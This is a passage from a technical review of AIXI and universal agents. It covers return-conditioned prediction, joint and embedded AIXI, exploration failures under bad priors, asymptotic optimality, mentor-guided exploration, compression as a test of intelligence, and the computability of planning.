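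Paster and colleagues therefore built ESPER, which trains a neural network to sort runs into groups. Knowing a run's group should help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. ESPER labels each run with its group's average return and trains the policy on these labels. In the gambling example, it would ideally group the runs by action and label the groups −8 and 5, so that asking for 5 selects the sure option. On a scale where 1.0 is the best possible expected return, ESPER scored 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, against 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning. In Connect Four with a randomized opponent, it scored 0.99 against 0.80.

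ESPER succeeds because its labels average over chance, as the sums in expectimax do, which the simpler method failed to do. Conditioning on the highest achievable label takes the place of expectimax's maximum. The system still plans in this limited sense, although it does part of the planning before it predicts any action.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI avoids self-delusion by assuming that its actions come from outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A real agent is part of its world, and its computations follow the same physical laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions together with its percepts.

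Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's distribution, $\xi_U$, to the combined stream of actions and percepts. To predict the result of an action, it uses the conditional probability $\xi_U(e_t\mid a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}a_t)$. It then plans with these probabilities using expectimax, as before. Because the mixture assigns probabilities to actions as well as percepts, each action now changes the weights of the hypotheses.

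Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent joint AIXI's predictor from learning a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the joint predictor assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards tends to 0.

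AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way. It includes the copying environment with some fixed prior weight, for example 1/1,000. Whatever the agent does, the mixture therefore assigns the whole sequence of observed rewards a probability of at least 1/1,000. That probability is the product of the probabilities assigned to each reward in turn, so over an infinite sequence these must approach 1.

The proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, and no program can compute the sequences that cause the failure. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to act well in reasonable environments. They also find that the predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if it redistributes the probability that non-terminating programs leave unassigned. They doubt that this partial remedy extends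 to environments that involve chance.

One can also convert each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so that only percepts affect its weight. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, up to a constant factor. It therefore also learns the copying environment. So a predictor can start from hypotheses about agent and world together, as long as it doesn't give them more weight for predicting the agent's actions.

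### An agent inside its own model

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the joint format but uses different hypotheses, called "universes", each of which describes an agent together with its surroundings. The mixture over universes provides both a self-model, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given that action. In the version closest to AIXI, the planner searches for the best policy using only the environment model.

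Joint AIXI has no correct hypothesis about itself, because its planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture. The embedded framework lets the programs it uses as hypotheses consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. One such oracle, the reflective universal inductor, gives the predictions of a mixture of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. This definition is circular, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists. The mixture then includes universes that contain suitable agents. This satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, and the agents' predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs.

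This removes the source of the error in the box game, where the model described an informed expert but an uninformed agent made the choices. An agent with an accurate self-model would learn that its choices are unrelated to the prize's location, so conditioning on a choice would correctly leave the probability at 1/2.

However, an action can be evidence about something it does not cause, and the embedded framework deliberately departs from AIXI in such cases. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. If the agent conditions on its own choice, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, because the copy will choose the same. If it instead treats its choice as an intervention, the probability $p$ that the copy cooperates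 does not change, so cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $4p+1$, which is always more.

Decision theorists call the rule that conditions on an action evidential decision theory, and the rule that intervenes on it causal decision theory. The paper argues for conditioning because the agent's decision is an event in the universe, and no outside force sets it. It adds that today's large sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

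The argument is strongest for correlations that the agent has learned accurately. But convergence is guaranteed only for the actual history, so the agent may have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes. It might assign a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its routine is a sign that it lives in a low-reward universe. It would then keep to the routine and never gather the evidence against this belief. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

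The guarantees also apply only to idealized agents, which are incomputable and must all consult the same oracle to predict each other consistently. According to the paper, practical approximations such as neural networks will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition.

### How much of an agent the predictor presupposes

Before AIXI's predictor can be used, someone must divide the symbols into actions and percepts and specify their order. The predictor does not need a policy, a search or a goal, because it treats rewards like any other part of the percept.

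The predictor assumes that actions carry no hidden information, and conditioning its predictions on actions cannot make this true. If AIXI's mixture were given the expert's records from the box game, it would learn to predict a prize in every opened box. This prediction would fail once an uninformed agent chose the boxes.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids this if the expert is available. The model predicts the expert's action, samples an action of its own, and continues from the result. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the model gives that action. The model learns to imitate the expert without treating its own choices as informed.

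Existing records are generally not enough to train an action-conditional predictor. If the model chooses a different action from the expert, the record does not show what would have followed. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021 and noted that more records of the same kind would not solve it. In the box game, even a million records of the expert would contain no frogs, but an agent that opened boxes at random would find one in about half of its attempts. The most direct way to train the predictor is therefore to let an agent act without the expert's information.

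## Does universal prediction guarantee optimal action?

When an agent acts for itself, its predictor gets the kind of data it needs, but only about the actions the agent takes. There is a simple argument that this limit does no lasting harm. AIXI's mixture ξ contains the true environment, μ, so its predictions converge to the truth. Since AIXI always takes the best action according to ξ, it should eventually take the best actions in μ.

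Hutter conjectured a version of this conclusion for all computable environments, but it turned out to be false. The mistake is in the first step. The agent's predictions converge for the actions it takes, but there may be better actions that it never tries.

### Convergence on the actions taken

Imagine an observer who knows AIXI's policy and watches its whole history. With the policy fixed, each candidate environment gives a single distribution over histories, so the observer has an ordinary sequence-prediction problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use this device to show that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own course of action approach the truth with probability 1. This property, on-policy convergence, also holds for values:

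$$V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu \to 0.$$

AIXI's policy satisfies $V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi \ge V^{\pi}_\xi$ for every policy π. To be optimal in the true environment μ, it would have to satisfy the same inequality with values computed under μ instead of ξ. On-policy convergence justifies this substitution on the left, where the policy is the agent's own, but not on the right, because ξ's estimate of π's value can stay wrong for as long as the agent acts differently from π.

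If we lower the prior probability of world B from 0.4 to 0.3, the two-world example from the first section shows that an agent can predict perfectly and still act suboptimally. The safe action still gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, and the risky action gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B. For an agent that always plans two steps ahead, trying the risky action first has an expected total reward of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, against 1.0 for playing safe. The agent plays safe, learns nothing, and faces the same choice with the same beliefs in the next cycle, so it never tries the risky action. It predicts every percept perfectly, but if it is in world B, it gets 0.5 less reward at every step than the risky action would give.

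How far ahead must an agent plan to escape? The first section gave a threshold for B's probability $p$, which is $1/(H+1)$ for a horizon of $H$ steps. It comes from requiring the risky opening to be worth more than playing safe:

$$pH + (1-p)\,\frac{H-1}{2} \;>\; \frac{H}{2}.$$

The first term covers world B, where the agent collects 1 at every step. The second covers world A, where it loses one step and then plays safe. At $p = 0.3$, the horizon must be at least three. For an agent that discounts by γ, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, the same formula with $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.95 it is 1/21.

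A sufficiently patient agent would therefore try the risky action. But one trial resolves all the uncertainty in this example, and AIXI's mixture contains worlds that are much harder to rule out.

### A patient agent that gives up

Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which a Bayesian agent explores for a while and then stops. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from that step on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ The discount factor is 0.9.

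At step 0, there is a probability of 1/4 that action 1 already pays. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the best policy includes some exploration. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This eliminates every starting step up to 100, and the hypothesis that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if we assume that another attempt would earn the maximum under all the remaining hypotheses, it is worth at most

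$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent gives up on action 1. If the payments were due to begin at step 200, it will miss them all.

Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI itself can fail in this way, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. Orseau (2013) gave another proof in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. According to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the key idea of the 2010 proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents have a principled way to balance exploring against exploiting what they know.

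### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Orseau's results concern a standard called asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter divided into two versions. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment μ of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the best achievable value and $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first $t$ steps goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's life.

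Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments. Their proof uses two environments that the policy cannot tell apart. In the first, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. With γ = 0.95, six downs in a row reduce the value at the start of the run from 0.5 to at most 0.37. For its value to approach 0.5, the policy must never play down six times in a row after some step $T$.

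The second environment is identical up to $T$. After that, the sixth consecutive down and every later down earn a reward of 1. The policy never plays a sixth consecutive down, so it receives the same percepts as in the first environment and its value stays at or below 0.5. Playing down continually would be worth $0.95^5$, or about 0.77.

For other discount functions the number of downs changes, but under the same construction any policy whose shortfall vanishes in the first environment still has a shortfall of at least 1/4 in the second. In Kim and Lee's statement of the theorem, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any tolerance ε below 1/4.

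A deterministic policy that is also computable cannot meet even the weak standard. An environment can run the policy's program to predict its next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy then always receives 0, when it could have received 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter do not think this should worry designers much, since the world generally doesn't seem to be working against one particular agent, although they note that an environment containing another learning agent might be closer to this case.

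### Two bad universal priors

In the failures described so far, AIXI stops exploring too soon. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI may never start exploring at all. A universal prior must give every computable environment a positive weight, but the sizes of those weights can vary greatly from one universal prior to another. They depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, which determines which environments have short programs.

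The "indifference prior" makes all policies equally good for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The prior is defined by a universal machine on which every program starts with a key of $m$ bits, one for each action. Before the rest of the program reads the actions, the machine scrambles them by flipping each action whose key bit is 1 and leaving the others unchanged. All keys have the same length and so the same weight. Whatever the agent does, each sequence of scrambled actions is equally likely, so the predicted percepts do not depend on the agent's choices. Since every policy is then optimal, AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

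The "dogmatic prior" instead makes AIXI follow one particular policy π, which can be any computable policy. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The mixture of ν and ξ is still universal because it contains everything in ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so their weights remain $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, respectively.

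With ε = 0.1, the weights on ν and ξ are 10/11 and 1/11. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Following π has the same expected value as it does under ξ. While that value is above 0.1, AIXI's only optimal action is the one π prescribes. Planning further ahead helped in the two-world example, but it doesn't help here because the predicted punishment never ends.

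Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI will also get only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would get by guessing at random. But with a horizon of a single step, AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction, because the prospect of losing later rewards can't influence it.

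### What bad priors do to measures of optimality

If an agent has a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter's construction works for every policy. Only finitely many histories are possible, and the policy has a positive value under ξ after each of them, so some ε is smaller than all these values. For any policy, some universal prior therefore makes its actions the only optimal ones throughout the agent's life. With an infinite lifetime, AIXI can still be made to match any computable policy's value to within any chosen margin, in every environment.

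Legg–Hutter intelligence has the same problem, since AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if it uses the same prior as the measure. If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and the measure does not, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has a weight of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread over the usual mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. By a similar construction, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some universal prior.

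Pareto optimality, another property that Hutter had proved for AIXI, does not depend on the choice of weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Any rival to a given policy acts differently from it after some history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

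### Why pure prediction is protected

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on a choice of machine, but an invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice. One machine can run another's programs if a compiler is placed in front of them, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for any sequence by at most the length of the compiler. The bound on total prediction error is proportional to program length, so it rises by at most a constant. Using the bound from the first section, a 100-bit compiler raises this bound on total squared error over an infinite sequence by at most about 35.

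No theorem is known that guarantees optimal action from AIXI's universal prediction, and the dogmatic prior gives reason not to expect one. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine defining this prior can run ordinary programs with a compiler of about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For ε = 0.1 this rounds up to 4 bits, which adds less than 1.5 to the predictor's error bound. Yet switching to this machine can keep the agent on a poor policy forever. A passive predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it gets the evidence it needs to correct its mistakes. An agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous avoids that action, and so never sees the evidence that would correct it.

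### Would a natural prior be enough?

One objection is that nobody would choose these priors, since the indifference prior requires a machine with no programs shorter than $m$ bits and the dogmatic prior has one policy built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine without relying on another machine that someone has already chosen. They cite Markus Müller, who looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another and proved that none exists.

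A more practical test requires short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and some familiar reference machine. This excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run ordinary programs. The test is much less effective against dogmatic priors. The compiler in one direction takes only a few bits, and the compiler in the other mainly has to describe the reference machine, the policy π and the number ε. If π is simple, such as "always take the first action", that description is short, so the test could admit the resulting prior even if it is strict enough to exclude dogmatic priors with more complicated policies.

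The reply is a stronger answer to the relativity of intelligence scores. People who agreed on a prior would also agree on the scores, and a sensible prior might prevent AIXI's worst failures. But it would not repair the argument that AIXI eventually acts optimally, because Orseau's result covers every fixed prior. The prior of the agent that gave up on action 1 was not dogmatic either. It assigned a probability of one half to the action eventually yielding reward, and spread that half smoothly over the steps at which the reward could start.

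### Classes in which AIXI explores enough

The argument succeeds for some narrower classes of environment. Hutter proved in 2002 that a Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimizing in any class that has a self-optimizing policy. Such a policy approaches the best achievable value in every environment of the class after any history, including histories that a different policy produced. Strong asymptotic optimality is less demanding because it covers only the histories that the policy itself produces.

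One such class is ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In a Markov decision process the current state contains everything relevant to the future, and in an ergodic one the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In the two-world example, the threshold $1/(H+1)$ falls towards zero as the horizon $H$ grows, so any positive probability of world B eventually justifies a trial.

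Leike and Hutter note that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, which has no self-optimizing policies. In that class, a growing horizon can prevent every deterministic policy from meeting even the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter's example is an agent that weights the reward at step $k$ by $1/(k(k+1))$, so that at age $t$ half of the remaining weight lies beyond age $2t$. An environment may hide its best rewards behind a run of apparently bad actions that lasts as long as the agent has already lived. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a deterministic agent would have to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, which prevents its average performance from converging.

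### Adding exploration to the planner

If AIXI explores too little, a designer can make it explore more, but occasional random actions are not enough in general environments, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Suppose an environment reveals some feature only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. Over an infinite lifetime, the expected number of times it explores at a revealing step is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

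Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent that explores in bursts. At step $t$ it starts a burst with probability $1/t$ and acts at random for $\log t$ steps. This produces only about 14 bursts in the first million steps, but later bursts are longer, so they eventually cover any fixed horizon. At other times the agent picks the first environment that fits its history from a fixed list and acts optimally for it.

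Thompson sampling is an older method, first devised for gambling machines with several arms. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In the two-world example with a prior of 0.3, the agent draws world B in about three periods out of ten and then tries the risky action. The chance that it has not tried it after ten periods is $0.7^{10}$, about 3%. Leike, Hutter and two colleagues proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in general environments.

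BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. While exploring, it behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent, which values only information. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration becomes rare. An optimistic agent instead acts on the most favourable hypothesis it cannot yet rule out. It would try the risky action immediately, because world B is the better of the two worlds.

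| Agent | What makes it explore | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Expected reward alone | Self-optimizing in some narrow classes |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts | Weak, in all deterministic computable environments, with geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | Acting on a sampled environment | Weak, in all computable environments |
| BayesExp | Expected information above a falling threshold | Weak, in all computable environments |
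| Optimistic agents | The most favourable remaining hypothesis | Asymptotic optimality in finite and compact classes |
| Inq | Random, more likely when it expects to learn more | Strong, in all computable environments, with a bounded horizon |

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives the guarantee for optimistic agents and also bounds the number of seriously suboptimal steps in deterministic environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Until then, nobody knew whether any policy could meet the strong standard in all computable probabilistic environments.

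Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to Inq because Inq chooses at random when to explore. A deterministic policy's value drops whenever it is about to play down six times. A random policy's value is an average over what it might do next, so it can approach the optimum if the probability of a long run of downs shrinks towards zero, even though such runs never stop. Kim and Lee's model-free agent also explores at random and comes within any chosen ε of the optimum.

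All these repairs change how the agent acts. BayesExp and Inq still use a Bayesian mixture over environments, as AIXI does, but they visit parts of the environment that AIXI would not.

### The cost of trying everything

Exploration does little harm in the two-world example because a failed trial loses only one step of reward. Suppose we add a world C, in which the risky action is a trap that makes every later reward 0. The probabilities are now 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C, with γ = 0.95. Trying the risky action is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.475 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 0.44, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the safe action, which is worth 0.5.

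An asymptotically optimal agent cannot take the safe action forever, because in world B it would lose 0.5 at every step. Worlds B and C look the same until the agent tries the risky action, so it must also try that action in world C, where it is ruined. It still meets the definition of asymptotic optimality afterwards, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of universal agents, concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments.

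Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in 2020. They assume that the true environment offers no way to collect nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, they prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognizable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. An agent that can no longer destroy itself in this sense has usually lost much of its power to act, so they call it incapacitated.

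The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring and the agent follows some course of action there only finitely many times. Another computable environment matches the true one except that following that course one more time leads to maximal rewards forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so in the second it never tries the course again, misses those rewards, and is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore follow every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often. If one of these has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

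A slightly weaker version of the theorem, about opportunities that occur regularly, applies to agents that are only weakly optimal. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the assumption about maximal rewards. Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids the issue by assuming ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues warn that exploration methods built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it doesn't hold.

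Seen this way, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimal agents. The reply was that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better, but how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Bayes-optimality alone therefore cannot ensure that an agent explores the right amount.

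### Learning from a mentor's exploration

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest standard, that the agent do at least as well as a mentor, who might be human. Most of the time, their agent, Mentee, maximizes expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI does. It explores only by letting the mentor choose the next action, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy.

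This repairs the original argument when the rival policy is the mentor's. Because the mentor sometimes acts, Mentee's predictions about the results of the mentor's policy converge to the truth, as do its predictions about its own. Both sides of the inequality $V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi \ge V^{\pi}_\xi$ then become accurate when π is the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

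Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, outperformed Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself in tests on a grid of 100 cells, averaged over 20 simulations. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever, and a dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random, and Mentee deferred to it on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The setting favors Mentee, since its mentor never enters a trap and the rival agents have no mentor. The proof for Mentee also doesn't guarantee overall safety, because Mentee may still misjudge an action the mentor has never taken and enter a trap while pursuing reward.

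## Does generality lie in the predictor alone?

A universal predictor does not guarantee good action, but there is still a respectable argument that AIXI's generality, meaning the range of environments it can adapt to, comes entirely from its predictor:

1. Expectimax is a short procedure, and AIXI uses the same one in every environment.
2. Everything in AIXI that changes with experience belongs to the mixture ξ, whose weights shift with each percept.
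3. An agent is general if it can adapt to many environments.
4. So AIXI's generality comes from its predictor.

Deep Blue shows the appeal of this argument. It searched through possible continuations of a chess game much as expectimax does, but it could only play chess because its model covered nothing else. The same kind of search would give something close to AIXI if it had unlimited time and used ξ in place of the rules of chess.

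### Compression as a test of intelligence

Hutter has funded a prize based on a similar idea. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* describes a prize of nominally €500,000 for losslessly compressing enwik9, a one-gigabyte snapshot of part of Wikipedia. Anyone who beats the record by 3% receives 3% of the money.

Compression measures prediction because arithmetic coding uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode a symbol to which the model gave probability $p$. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/16 takes four. The length of the archive is roughly the total number of these bits, so a model that predicts Wikipedia better produces a smaller file. The size of the program counts too, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside it.

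Predicting text well seems to require knowledge of what the text is about. Mahoney pointed out in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that answering "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge as completing "Roses are". Mahoney (2006) argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. The contest's FAQ suggests that people might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 megabytes, and that a program that did better should be smarter than they are.

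Taken literally, this would make a program intelligent even if it never chose an action. Hutter supports the premises about AIXI but does not draw the strict conclusion. The FAQ calls prediction "key for being able to act well", but adds that sequential decision theory turns a model into rational actions. It names compression and utility maximization as the key concepts in a definition of intelligence. In 2012, Hutter counted both learning and planning as key elements of his theory.

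Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubted that either prediction or reward describes minds far above the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, and prediction might then matter less to them. He also quoted Mahoney's remark that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, although their intelligence does not seem to come from prediction. Goertzel called these thoughts speculative, and he gave no case in which a good predictor falls short. A reader made a more useful point in a comment on the post, which was that forecasting produces an enormous tree of possible futures and an intelligent agent has to prune it.

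### Measuring prediction and measuring action

Whether the generality comes from the predictor depends partly on how we measure it. One measure, which doesn't involve actions, adds up a predictor's errors on every computable sequence, giving simpler sequences more weight. Solomonoff induction does best by this measure. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on its errors for sequences that involve chance. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, so its excess errors become a vanishing fraction of the total as $E$ grows.

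Legg–Hutter intelligence instead counts only reward, so it depends only on the agent's actions and the choice of prior. The two measures agree best in guessing games, where the environment shows a sequence and gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next symbol. The guesses do not affect the sequence, so the planner only has to name the most likely symbol. Even here, Hutter found that only weak results about AIXI's success could be proved, and a dogmatic prior can make it guess badly.

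In other environments, an agent can predict perfectly and still get almost none of the available reward. Suppose one door gives a reward of 0.01 every time an agent opens it. Another gives nothing the first time and 1 every time after that. An agent with a perfect model of both doors, but a planner that looks only one step ahead, compares 0.01 with 0 and opens the first door. It makes the same choice at every later step, so over many steps it gets about a hundredth of the reward it could have had. A planner that looks two steps ahead would choose the other door.

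An agent can also do well without a predictor. The four-line table that reproduces expectimax in the two-world example earns exactly as much as expectimax, and it contains no predictor. The thesis that generality lies in the predictor alone is true by definition if generality means low prediction error. It is a substantive claim only if generality means success at acting in many environments, and the one-step planner is then a counterexample. AIXI can benefit from its predictor's generality because its planner is also general.

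### A perfect model of a difficult problem

Expectimax fits on one line, but finding a good plan can be hard even with a perfect predictor. For example, a door might have 60 switches and a printed list of conditions, each about three switches, such as "switch 3 is on, switch 17 is off, or switch 42 is on". The door opens if the switches satisfy every condition. Anyone with the list can predict perfectly whether a given setting will open the door, but a computer that checked a million settings per second could take more than 36,000 years to find one that does. Cleverer methods solve many such puzzles quickly, but no known method is quick on all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

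Board games have the same structure. The rules of chess and Go are short and predict the position after any move with certainty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a perfect simulator of the rules, so it had nothing to learn about how moves change the board. Unlike the door example, these games involve an opponent whose moves the rules do not predict, but the rules alone determine which moves win against every possible reply.

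Genewein and colleagues write that giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess. Progress has come from making search more efficient, for instance by estimating a position's value instead of playing every continuation to the end.

### The complexity of planning with a known model

Leike and Hutter review earlier theorems about planning for an agent that knows the environment's probabilities.

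| What the agent knows and sees | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| Known probabilities, visible state | P-complete |
| Known probabilities, partly hidden state, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Known probabilities, partly hidden state, infinite horizon | Undecidable |

P-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which here means time bounded by a power of the size of the table of states. This bound is useful only if the table is small, and chess, for example, has short rules but far too many positions to list.

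Hidden states make planning harder because the agent must prepare for every sequence of observations it might receive. In Tiger, listening gives one of two reports, so ten listens can produce 1,024 sequences, and a complete plan needs a response to each. The PSPACE-complete question is whether any policy has an expected value above a given threshold. A computer can answer it with a manageable amount of memory, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The question remains PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions only reveal the hidden state and never change it. The agent then only has to learn what is hidden, but choosing which observations to make is still hard, even when it knows exactly what each one would mean.

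Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can answer the general question when the horizon is infinite. This holds even when the environment is a finite table and the agent knows every number in it.

### Which part makes AIXI incomputable?

Incomputability is a stronger reason to think the predictor is the difficult part. Logicians rank incomputable problems by the arithmetical hierarchy, in which each level requires an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for the level below. A function is limit computable if an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to its value. No ordinary program can do this for functions higher in the hierarchy.

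In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) placed several versions of Solomonoff's predictor in this hierarchy. The conditional probabilities that the standard version uses to predict the next symbol are limit computable. In their paper on AIXI, they found that the whole agent, as Hutter first defined it with an infinite horizon, is not limit computable. Neither of the two reasons has much to do with searching for good actions.

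One reason is that actions can tie. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, a program's estimates of their values keep getting closer, but it can never rule out a tiny difference. An agent that accepts any action within some ε of the best avoids this problem. The other reason is that Hutter's original definition counts reward only in futures that never end, while some hypotheses in the mixture stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and is followed by an endless future without reward. Under the original definition, AIXI picks the action that gives 0.01. Leike and Hutter replaced this definition with one that counts every reward received. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable, like its predictor.

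If we replace ξ with a known, computable environment that never ends, ε-optimal planning is computable, provided that the discounting is computable. This is consistent with the undecidability theorem, which concerns exact questions about an unlimited future. An agent that discounts and tolerates small errors can ignore rewards beyond a certain time. So the incomputability of a nearly optimal AIXI comes from the predictor.

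But a computable calculation can take arbitrarily long. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the method in Leike and Hutter's proof can cut the future off after 104 steps. With only two actions and two percepts per step, there are still $4^{104}$, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$, possible histories. No machine would ever finish this calculation, although the planner's contribution is negligible in computability theory.

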